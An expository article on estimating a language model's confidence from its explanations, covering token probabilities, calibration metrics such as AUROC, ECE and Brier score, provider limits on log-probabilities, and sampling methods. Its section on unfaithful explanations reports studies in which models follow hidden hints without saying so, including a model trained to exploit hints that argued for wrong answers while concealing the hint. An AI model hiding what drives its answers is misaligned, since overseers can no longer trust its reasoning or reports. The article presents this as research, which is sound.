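# Estimating a language model's uncertainty from its explanations instead of its token probabilities

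## Confidence scores and where they can be read from

Explanation-based uncertainty estimation judges how far to trust a language model's answer by examining the explanations the model writes for it. Large language models write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so people who build on them want a confidence score, a number for each answer that tracks its chance of being correct. A system can use this score to decide when to withhold an answer, pass the question to a stronger model, or refer it to a person.

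A confidence score can come from the probabilities a language model assigns to words, from the figure it writes when a user asks how sure it is, or from its explanations. Researchers who use explanations compare their scores with those from the other two sources. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) also surveys methods that use the model's internal activations. These methods require access to the model's weights, and most also require a classifier trained on labelled examples.

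### From word probabilities to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Random drawing is why the same question can get different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary.

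Softmax turns any set of logits into fractions that sum to 1, so the 0.67 does not necessarily mean a 67% chance of being right. Becker and Soatto (2024) point out in *Cycles of Thought* that in most cases nothing guarantees that these probabilities match the actual rate of correct answers. The model first learns to predict text that people have written, so a mistake that many people write down is a probable continuation. Further training on human ratings shifts the probabilities again, according to research that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite in *ConfidenceBench*.

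A token probability also applies to one particular wording of an answer. In an example from Liang and colleagues, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but the model has to divide its probability between them. The model could be quite confident about the amount and still give each wording a middling probability.

A token-probability score also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models to four sets of questions fixed and changed only the text before each answer when they measured its token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had first produced the answer. Neither is the true score, so anyone who reports a token-probability baseline has to say which text came before the answer.

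### One question scored three ways

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents is tempting. Suppose a small model answers "10 cents". The figures that follow are invented.

The first score is the product of the token probabilities. If "10" had a probability of 0.67 and "cents" had 0.90 after it, the score is 0.60. For the second score, the user asks the model how sure it is, and it writes "95%". For the third, the user has the model solve the puzzle five times, sampling its tokens at random. It sets up an equation and gets 5 cents three times, and subtracts the dollar from $1.10 and gets 10 cents twice. The original answer of 10 cents therefore scores two out of five, or 0.40.

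That count uses only the final answer from each working. A reader could also check the steps: if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.00, which is only 90 cents more, so the working contradicts the question. A score can therefore use the content of explanations as well as their conclusions. The example doesn't prove anything in favour of explanations, though, because all five workings could have contained the same subtraction, and the third score would then have been a perfect 1.

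The common term "verbalised confidence" is confusing here because an explanation is verbal too. It refers to the second score, the 95%, and "self-reported confidence" is a clearer name. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes "verbalization-based" methods, which take a number or a hedge from the model's reply, from "explanation-based" ones, which look for weaknesses in a piece of reasoning or compare several pieces. (Black-box methods need only the text a model returns.) Similar prompts can fall into different categories. One popular prompt has the model reason first and then give a percentage. Wang and Zhang class it as verbalization-based because the percentage is the score and nothing examines the reasoning. They class a similar prompt, in which the model rereads its own reasoning for flaws before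 revising the percentage, as explanation-based.

Hedges such as "I think" or "it is likely" are also self-reports, and they are a poor basis for estimating a model's uncertainty. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models use each hedge consistently, even if not as a human would. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence from how rarely its other sampled responses contradicted that sentence, and averaged this for each hedge. For GPT-5, these averages differed from the estimated confidence by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Ranking hedges by average confidence gave a fairly steady order across tasks for most models, but much of that steadiness came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the rank correlation for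 Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

### The methods that serve as baselines

**Sequence probability** multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed from the question *x* and the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Every further token shrinks the product. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12, while two give 0.81, though the model was equally sure at every step. The usual remedy, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, is to normalise by length. **Length-normalised probability** is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or equivalently the exponential of their average logarithm:

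exp( (1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

For the "10 cents" answer, the geometric mean is the square root of 0.60, about 0.77. Averaging can hide uncertainty about an important token. If nineteen routine tokens in a twenty-token sentence each have probability 0.99 and the one name that matters has probability 0.3, the geometric mean is still 0.93. Length can also carry information about errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares every estimator it tests with the plain token count, a control that is easy to copy.

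**Token entropy** is calculated from the whole distribution at one position, regardless of which token the program picked. The formula is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the toy distribution of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 has an entropy of 0.83, compared with 1.10 for three equally likely tokens and 0 for certainty. Averaging over positions gives one figure for an answer. The full distribution is often unavailable for closed models, but *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) notes that their providers frequently return the few most probable tokens, which is enough for an estimate.

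*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced **P(True)**. The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True" in the reply. Although the model is assessing its own answer, the score is a token probability, so the method still needs access to token probabilities.

A **stated percentage** can be read from the model's text alone, but the wording of the request matters. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares three kinds of request. The first asks for an answer and one number, which lets the model focus on the answer it already favors. The second asks for the best few candidates with a probability for each. The third requires the probabilities to sum to 1, with "None of the above" as an option on open questions, so more confidence in one answer leaves less for the others.

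**Answer agreement**, also known as self-consistency, is the share of sampled responses that reach the same final answer. In the bat-and-ball case, it was 0.40. Answers that are letters or numbers can be compared directly, but free-text answers require a method for judging which ones count as the same.

**Semantic entropy** makes that decision as part of the method. A language model or a trained classifier compares sampled answers in pairs and puts two in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. With p_k as the share of samples in cluster *k*, the score is −Σ p_k log p_k. Say that the five workings ended in "5 cents", "$0.05", "five cents", "10 cents" and "$0.10". These are five different strings, with an entropy of log 5, or 1.61, but grouped by meaning they form clusters of three and two, with an entropy of 0.67. The original version weights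 each cluster by the probabilities of its members, so it needs token probabilities. A later version uses only the shares p_k, so it doesn't need them. According to work that Liang and colleagues cite, both versions tend to give scores that are too low when there are few samples, because the samples miss meanings that the model would sometimes produce.

| Score | What it reads | Calls to the model | Text alone is enough |
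|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, plain or length-normalised | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | One | No |
| Token entropy | Distribution over the vocabulary at each position | One | No |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" in a follow-up reply | Two | No |
| Stated percentage | A number in the reply | One | Yes |
| Answer agreement | Final answers of several samples | Several | Yes |
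| Semantic entropy | Meanings of several samples | Several, plus entailment checks | Yes, with cluster shares |

The two entropies measure how widely the model's output spreads for a question, and a high value means doubt, whereas the other scores apply to a particular answer and a high value means trust. Reversing an entropy's sign is enough for ranking answers, but converting it into a value that can be read as a probability requires labelled examples. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 from each dataset for this kind of tuning.

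### Measuring whether a score is any good

Every measure below needs each answer to be labelled right or wrong. Researchers have to choose a labelling rule, such as an exact match with a reference or a judgement that the meaning is the same, and Liang and colleagues complain that papers often don't state it. Once the answers are labelled, a score can be assessed for two separate properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Calibration means that scores match the share of answers that are right, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right.

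For example, a model might give four answers with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, where only the first and third are right.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Here the right answers scored 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.8 and 0.4, which makes four right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 and 0.8, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would not change it. If a model writes "95%" after nearly every answer, most pairs are tied and its AUROC is near 0.5.

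The simplest check of calibration compares mean confidence with accuracy. The mean score here is 0.675 and half the answers are right, so the scores are too high by 0.175 on average. But overconfidence on some answers can offset underconfidence on others. **Expected calibration error** (ECE) therefore groups answers into bins by score and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The result depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, the four answers have an ECE of 0.175. With ten equal bins, each answer is alone in its bin, the gaps are 0.1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, and the ECE is 0.425. The difference is extreme because there are only four answers, but the same problem affects small test sets.

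The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where right counts as 1 and wrong as 0, so it needs no bins. For these four answers it is (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.2425. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting its actual belief. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 always results in exactly 0.25, so these four confidence scores do only slightly better than that.

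Confidence scores can help separate successes from failures even when they are badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each before trying. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, the mean stated probability was 0.617, but the model settled only nine, a rate of 0.103. ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. The scores were useless as probabilities, but they were still useful for deciding which conjectures to try first. AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of 0.75 or more included four of the nine successes. The AUROC estimate is imprecise because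 there were only nine successes. These were also forecasts of future work, whereas most confidence scores are for an answer already given.

The difference between calibration and ranking determines what is worth fixing in a confidence score. A set of labelled answers is often enough to learn that answers given a confidence of 0.8 are correct only 40% of the time, and to relabel the scores accordingly. Relabelling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change AUROC, so it can't fix a score that ranks answers badly.

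Kim and Kang also found that ranking was the most sensitive to the choice of preceding text. With the same answers and labels, the average AUROC of length-normalised token probability was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Self-reported confidence scored 0.702, so a researcher could make either baseline look stronger by choosing which text precedes the answer.

The **risk-coverage curve** describes a system that answers only when its confidence score is high enough. It plots the error rate among the answers kept (risk) against the share of answers kept (coverage), adding answers from the highest score down. In the example, the error rate is 0 with one answer kept, 1/2 with two, 1/3 with three and 1/2 with four. The average of these rates, 0.33, is a simple version of the area under the curve (AURC), and lower is better.

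Some papers report AURC so that higher is better. Becker and Soatto give it a best value of 1 and a worst value equal to the model's accuracy, which amounts to plotting accuracy where others plot error. In the example, that version is 0.67. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses AURC for the version where lower is better and reports the area under the accuracy-rejection curve as a separate measure where higher is better. The two measures hold the same information. For sequence probability on one small model and a set of trivia questions, the results are 77.48% and 22.51%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. AURC values from different papers are comparable only if they use the same direction.

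Whether the curve plots accuracy or error, the area under it depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the model. Even a perfect ordering of the four answers would reach only 0.79 in the accuracy version, because half of them are wrong. Agnimo and colleagues correct for this with the prediction-rejection ratio, which divides the score's improvement over random ordering by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.67 − 0.50) / (0.79 − 0.50), or about 0.57.

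### How well self-reported confidence does

Asking a model to state its confidence is a recent idea. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) obtained usable confidence statements by fine-tuning, or further training on examples. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used only a prompt and found the stated figures better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling from the model. However, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that the stated figures were often too high and that agreement among sampled answers was a better guide to confidence, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

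By July 2026, Brier scores for stated confidence varied widely between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a percentage with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, compared with 0.105 for a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing among four options and stating 25% each time. A score above 0.1875 doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration, since a model that was right half the time and always said 50% would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.25. But no perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's stated confidence was miscalibrated.

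Even a newer model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol's mean stated confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy at telling real portraits from generated ones. Some models from a month earlier had been overconfident by up to 29 points. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all of its confidence scores fell between 90 and 100, which leaves little room to rank its answers by confidence.

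## Why use explanations, and what the argument assumes

Researchers give four reasons for estimating a model's uncertainty from its explanations. Providers of commercial models often withhold token probabilities, and the probabilities are hard to interpret even when they are available. These two reasons favour any method that works from text, including counting how often the model gives each answer. The other two favour explanations in particular. A correct answer should have better reasons behind it than competing answers, and readers can see where a written argument goes wrong.

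### Access to probabilities and reasoning text

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) points out that many closed models do not return log-probabilities, the logarithms of token probabilities. At OpenAI, availability depends on whether the model reasons. Its reasoning models write hidden working before the visible reply, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two return no token probabilities. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", so under the same rule they would not return them either.

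When OpenAI does allow requests for token probabilities, the probabilities describe a model that answers without reasoning, and its answer may differ from the one the developer wants to score. The feature has also worked inconsistently. One developer wanted to use log-probabilities to estimate confidence in classification labels, but reported in a forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that the list of log-probabilities came back empty whenever the reply had to follow a fixed data format.

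Google has withdrawn log-probabilities from its recent models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why those two models returned none when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did, and was told that this is intended for all 3.X models. Anthropic's compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute its token probabilities directly.

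The same companies also withhold the full reasoning text. OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning but provides a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes optional summaries and an encrypted record of the rest. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, which newer Claude models leave out by default. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and several others may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in a reply. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, by contrast, describes a separate field that returns the chain of thought as text.

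A developer who wants explanations from a leading closed model therefore has to use the provider's summary of the hidden reasoning or ask for a justification in the reply. Neither is the original reasoning. A summary could omit mistakes or hesitation, which an uncertainty score needs to take into account. The model writes a justification after it has reached an answer in its hidden reasoning, so the justification may leave out alternatives that the model considered and dropped.

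The access argument is sound against token-probability scores, which nobody can use on a model that returns no token probabilities. But it doesn't favor explanations over other methods that need only text, such as answer agreement, stated percentages, and the separate small model that Hayes and colleagues train to predict whether a response is right.

### What a token probability measures

Because a model divides its probability among wordings such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", the probability of an answer *a* is really a sum over the set W(*a*) of all its wordings:

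p(a | x) = Σ p(y | x), over every wording y in W(a)

Suppose that one answer has three wordings, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and a rival answer has only one, with a probability of 0.30. The rival's wording is the most probable string, even though the first answer has twice the rival's probability, a total of 0.60. This problem nearly disappears on multiple-choice questions, where a single letter stands for each answer, and is worst for sentences and paragraphs, which have too many possible wordings to list.

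Even if we could sum a model's token probabilities over every wording of an answer, the total might not match the chance that the answer is correct. Becker and Soatto cite findings that token probabilities shift when someone rephrases the question. Training on human feedback can also have a large effect on how well the probabilities match accuracy. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave an expected calibration error of 0.007 for the base model on a set of multiple-choice questions, and 0.074 after further training. Training on human feedback rewards responses that people prefer, so it can raise the probability of a preferred response without making that response more likely to be correct.

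Explanations help with the wording problem because a researcher can group the answers they lead to by meaning. They don't help as much with the effects of training. If a developer samples 100 explanations and 80 of them end in the same answer, the 0.80 is an estimate of the model's own probability of reaching that answer through any explanation. Human feedback has reshaped the distribution these samples come from, and counting them doesn't undo that. A score that doesn't just estimate the model's probabilities has to use something else about the explanations, such as their quality.

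Becker and Soatto also want to use explanations because correcting a miscalibrated score with labelled examples is only reliable while new questions resemble those examples. A model writes each explanation for a particular question, so a check on the explanation may carry over to new material better than a correction learned from other questions. This is still mostly a hope, since the check itself could work well on physics and badly on law.

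### Good reasons for one answer and none for its rivals

Becker and Soatto start from the premise that people are confident in an answer when it has likely explanations and no other answer has a reasonable one. This is the coverage argument, since the explanations have to cover competing answers as well as the preferred one.

A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. We can find the journey time by adding the 20 minutes before 10:00 to the 75 minutes after it, or by subtracting 25 minutes from the two hours between 9:40 and 11:40. Both methods give 95 minutes. Someone could instead get 135 minutes by subtracting 940 from 1115 and reading the result, 175, as 1 hour 75 minutes, but that explanation wrongly assumes that an hour has 100 minutes. Of the two answers, only 95 minutes is supported by sound explanations.

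Suppose a model is asked how many days a hotel guest stays from Monday to Friday. The answer is four if you count nights and five if you count both end days, and each answer has a good explanation. The model might say "five" on every attempt, and this perfect agreement would not show that "four" is just as defensible. A developer would learn that only by also getting an explanation for "four".

The coverage argument is the strongest of the four, and I think the only one that requires explanations, but it needs some way to tell sound explanations from unsound ones. The probability a model assigns to an explanation is a poor guide. Becker and Soatto compared the average token log-probabilities of explanations for right and wrong answers, and found that a likely explanation does not always support a correct answer. They also give the example of "the answer is always (a)", which would lead a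 model confidently to one option and might be right on the question at hand, but would be useless on others. Their method weights each explanation by a judgement of whether it follows from the question, then averages over the answers that the explanations lead to. The same language model makes that judgement, so it may miss errors it made in the explanation.

### Finding where the doubt lies

A reviewer who sees only a score of 0.60 knows to be careful but not what to check. An explanation can narrow the search. In the train example, a reviewer who sees the subtraction of 940 from 1115 knows which step to check, and a developer who sees the same step in many failures knows what to fix.

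Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, argue that uncertainty scores based on final answers don't capture flaws in the reasoning. Several lines of reasoning can reach the same answer even though some contain inconsistencies or leaps in logic, so answer agreement would be high despite the weak steps. Da and colleagues therefore prompt the model to list the sub-questions it needs to settle, answer each one, and connect them into a graph of steps. They can then look for uncertainty in individual steps and in how the steps depend on one another.

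The graph helps a person check the answer, but it is a new explanation that the model constructs in response to a series of prompts, so its weak point may not be where the original answer went wrong. A reviewer can still conclude that this argument fails to support the answer. Concluding that the model was unsure at that step requires a further assumption about how explanations relate to answers.

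### Two assumptions

Every explanation-based score that uses several samples assumes that those samples represent the answers the model has a real chance of giving and its reasons for them. A small sample can miss some of these by chance. If a model would give a rival answer on 10% of attempts, five samples miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and twenty miss it 12% of the time. Providers have also removed some control over sampling. OpenAI tells developers to leave out the temperature setting when a GPT-6 model reasons, and DeepSeek accepts the setting in thinking mode but ignores it.

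Drawing more samples won't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. Hayes and colleagues drew repeated responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and computed semantic entropy, answer agreement and several related scores. On hard reasoning questions, these scores separated right from wrong responses barely better than chance, and they still did worse than the team's trained predictor when more samples were drawn. The same procedure worked as expected on easy questions with short answers.

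A score that reads the content of explanations also assumes that their quality varies with correctness. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose a checker passes 90% of the explanations that a model writes for right answers and 30% of those it writes for wrong ones. These figures are invented. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.3, or 3. In general, after *k* independent passes:

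odds after = odds before × (pass rate when right / pass rate when wrong)ᵏ

An answer that starts at even odds has a 75% probability of being correct after one pass and 96% after three. If wrong answers got equally good explanations, the ratio would be 1 and no number of passes would change the odds. The formula also assumes that the explanations are independent. Three explanations that rest on the same false premise are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so the probability should be nearer 75% than 96%.

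Some evidence suggests that the text of a response varies with its correctness. Hayes and colleagues trained their predictor on responses from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and on any reasoning text the providers exposed. On 1,953 responses to new questions, it had an AUROC of 0.863. To check whether it had only learned which questions are hard, they looked separately at 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. The predictor still ranked the right responses higher. Deleting every hedge word changed AUROC by only 0.0015, so the predictor wasn't relying on hedges.

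That is encouraging for scoring explanations, with two reservations. The predictor also saw labels naming the benchmark and the model, and its AUROC was 0.813 without them. A language model that judged the same responses without special training scored only 0.532. The text seems to contain a signal that an ordinary reader, human or machine, may miss by only asking whether the argument looks right.

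### Evidence that explanations are unfaithful

The main objection to this approach is that an explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation plausible if it seems coherent to people, useful if it helps them reach their goal, and faithful if it matches the model's underlying decision process. Sun warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations may give users unjustified confidence and hide the ways a model fails.

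Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can omit something that influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks and added a cue that favoured a particular answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer while claiming to have no firm view. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting the answer a cue favoured, and only one mentioned the cue.

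The models gave other reasons instead. One task asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the cue, the model answered yes and explained that the eighteen is part of a football pitch. When the cue was added, it answered no, on the grounds that the phrase probably referred to American football or golf. Some of the unfaithful explanations in the study contained no obvious error.

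Unlike those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 were trained to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using it. On average, Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer than its faithful ones, averaging about 2,060 tokens against 1,440.

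Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is more worrying for confidence scores. They trained a model in six environments that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the environments its chain of thought mentioned them less than 2% of the time. It often wrote an elaborate argument for the wrong answer.

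Planted hints might exaggerate unfaithfulness, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. The researchers found such unfaithful pairs at rates of 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. So a model can fail to mention most planted hints and still rarely contradict itself in this way.

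The difficulty of the cue also matters. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment with clues that were hard to decode. Among roughly 21,000 chains of thought on the difficult clues, METR found three in which the model clearly used the clue, did not show this in its reasoning, and could not work the clue out unaided. A model can follow a simple suggestion without mentioning it, but it tends to write down at least part of a long computation.

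These results come from models from 2023 to 2025, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for models from late 2026. Outside researchers would struggle to repeat the tests on the newest closed models because they can no longer see the raw chains of thought. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the hint may have been missing from the reasoning, or the model that wrote the summary may have left it out. Sun's thesis also examines whether existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are reliable.

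### Whether a score needs faithful explanations

A confidence score only has to be higher when answers are more often right, and it can do that without revealing what caused them. If wrong answers tend to come with contradictory or strained explanations, those explanations are useful evidence even when the model invented them afterwards. The predictor of Hayes and colleagues uses only regularities in how right and wrong responses read, so it doesn't assume anything about whether the explanations are faithful.

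I find this reply convincing for questions similar to those used to test the score. It is much weaker when a cue that the explanations never mention pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

Suppose a user adds "I'm fairly sure it's B" to a question whose answer is C, and this remark causes the model to write five explanations that conclude B, each for a different plausible reason. Answer agreement is 1.0, a reviewer finds no obvious flaw, and no explanation supports another answer. By the coverage argument, B deserves the greatest trust. The variety of reasons makes B look even more reliable because the explanations seem independent, even though the user's remark led to all five.

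The cue changes the pass rates in the earlier arithmetic. If the checker now passes 80% of the explanations for wrong answers, up from 30%, each pass should multiply the odds by only 0.9/0.8, and three passes should raise an answer from even odds to 59%. A score tuned on questions without cues would still be 96%. A faithful explanation would have prevented this by stating that the model was following the user's suggestion, so the reviewer would have known to discount the rest.

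A developer can test for cues they can think of. They can remove the user's opinion, shuffle the options, or reverse a comparison as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and see whether the model's conclusion changes. If it does, the confidence score should fall, however good the explanations look. These tests can't detect a cue that nobody suspects, or a misconception the model learned in training that no change to the prompt will remove.

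Faithfulness matters more for diagnosing errors than for estimating uncertainty. A flawed step in an unfaithful explanation may still help predict that the answer is wrong, but correcting that step won't necessarily change the answer. For example, if the explanation contains a mistake about football pitches but the model was actually following the user's hint, improving the model's knowledge of football pitches won't fix the error.

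## Sampling the explanations

In the example of the user who was fairly sure of B, all five explanations came from one prompt. A developer can collect explanations in other ways, and each choice changes the score for the same model and question. Some of these choices matter more than the formula that computes the score from the explanations.

### Explaining before or after the answer

A language model writes from left to right, so only text that comes before the answer can influence it. If the model explains first, the probability of an answer *a* is a sum over all the explanations *e* it might write:

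p(a | x) = Σ p(e | x) × p(a | x, e)

If the model answers first, it draws the answer straight from the question and then writes an explanation to go with it:

p(a, e | x) = p(a | x) × p(e | x, a)

When the model answers before explaining, the answers in five samples vary only as much as its immediate guesses do. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, answer agreement for "10 cents" might be about 0.9 when the model answers at once and about 0.4 when it sets up an equation first.

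The main evidence for explaining first comes from Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*. They tested 11 models on nine datasets of maths problems, multi-step questions, robot planning and family relationships. For each question they drew 40 samples at a temperature of 0.4 and took the most common answer as the prediction. They then computed three scores: agreement (the share of samples with the most common answer), a version of entropy, and the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. The gap can differ between cases where agreement is the same. If one answer has 50% of the samples, agreement is 0.50 however the rest are split, but the gap is 0.01 if a single rival has 49% and 0.44 if nine rivals split the other 50% equally.

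Lyu and colleagues compared a prompt that asked only for the answer with four that asked for an explanation first. The four explanation formats were ordinary prose, a series of sub-questions, a computer program, and sub-questions mixed with code. Explaining first clearly improved the Brier scores of the three OpenAI models, the two larger Llama models and both versions of Mistral 7B. The smallest Llama model and the Olmo models did not show the same improvement.

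Part of this gain probably comes from better answers rather than better confidence scores. Lyu and colleagues report that explanations also raised accuracy, which affects the Brier score. If every answer gets the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy, the confidence scores can't rank the answers, but the Brier score still improves from 0.24 to 0.16 when accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. AUROC would have shown more directly whether explanations help tell right answers from wrong ones.

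Lyu and colleagues did not test explanations written after the answer. For measuring answer agreement, these should work about as well as no explanation, since the answer is already fixed when the explanation begins. They are more useful to a developer who wants to review the content of explanations, because each one concerns the exact answer the user will see, and the developer can request one for an answer that another system has already given.

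In the same experiments, the Brier score for answer agreement got worse with further training. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.183 to 0.216 after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses. Olmo 7B's rose from 0.202 to 0.239 after instruction tuning, then to 0.268 after training on human preferences. These are only two families of small models, and some of the change may again come from accuracy. Even so, a developer who has tested an uncertainty score on a base model should test it again on the tuned version.

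### One explanation for each candidate answer

So far, the model has chosen which answer to argue for. On a multiple-choice question, the developer can instead ask for an explanation of each option, as the method "Think Twice Before Trusting" does. In the hotel example, the model would have to argue for "four" as well as "five".

The drawback is that the developer has fixed the number of explanations at one per answer, so that number no longer carries any information and the score has to come entirely from a judgement of the explanations' content. Open questions also need an extra step to produce the candidate answers, and an answer that the model fails to list gets no explanation.

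### Repeating the prompt or rewording it

The simplest way to collect free-form explanations is to send the same prompt several times. This shows how much the model's output varies for one wording of the question, but a model can answer one wording very consistently and still give a different answer to another.

*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3. Asked whether Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar, the model wrongly answered "No" with a probability of 92%. Repeating that prompt would have produced "No" about nine times in ten. Rewording the question revealed the model's uncertainty. Across four other phrasings, it answered "No" twice and "Yes" twice, each time with a probability between 83% and 97%.

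SPUQ, short for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification", turns this into a score. A language model writes *k* paraphrases of the original question x₀ in a single call. The model under test answers the original and each paraphrase, giving y₀, y₁, … , y_k. The confidence in y₀ is its average similarity to the other answers, with more weight on paraphrases that stay close to the original question:

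c = Σ s(y₀, yᵢ) × wᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = s(x₀, xᵢ) and i runs from 1 to k

Here *s* measures the similarity of two texts, from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no questions, *s* is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. With equal weights, the Jay-Z answer scores 0.50.

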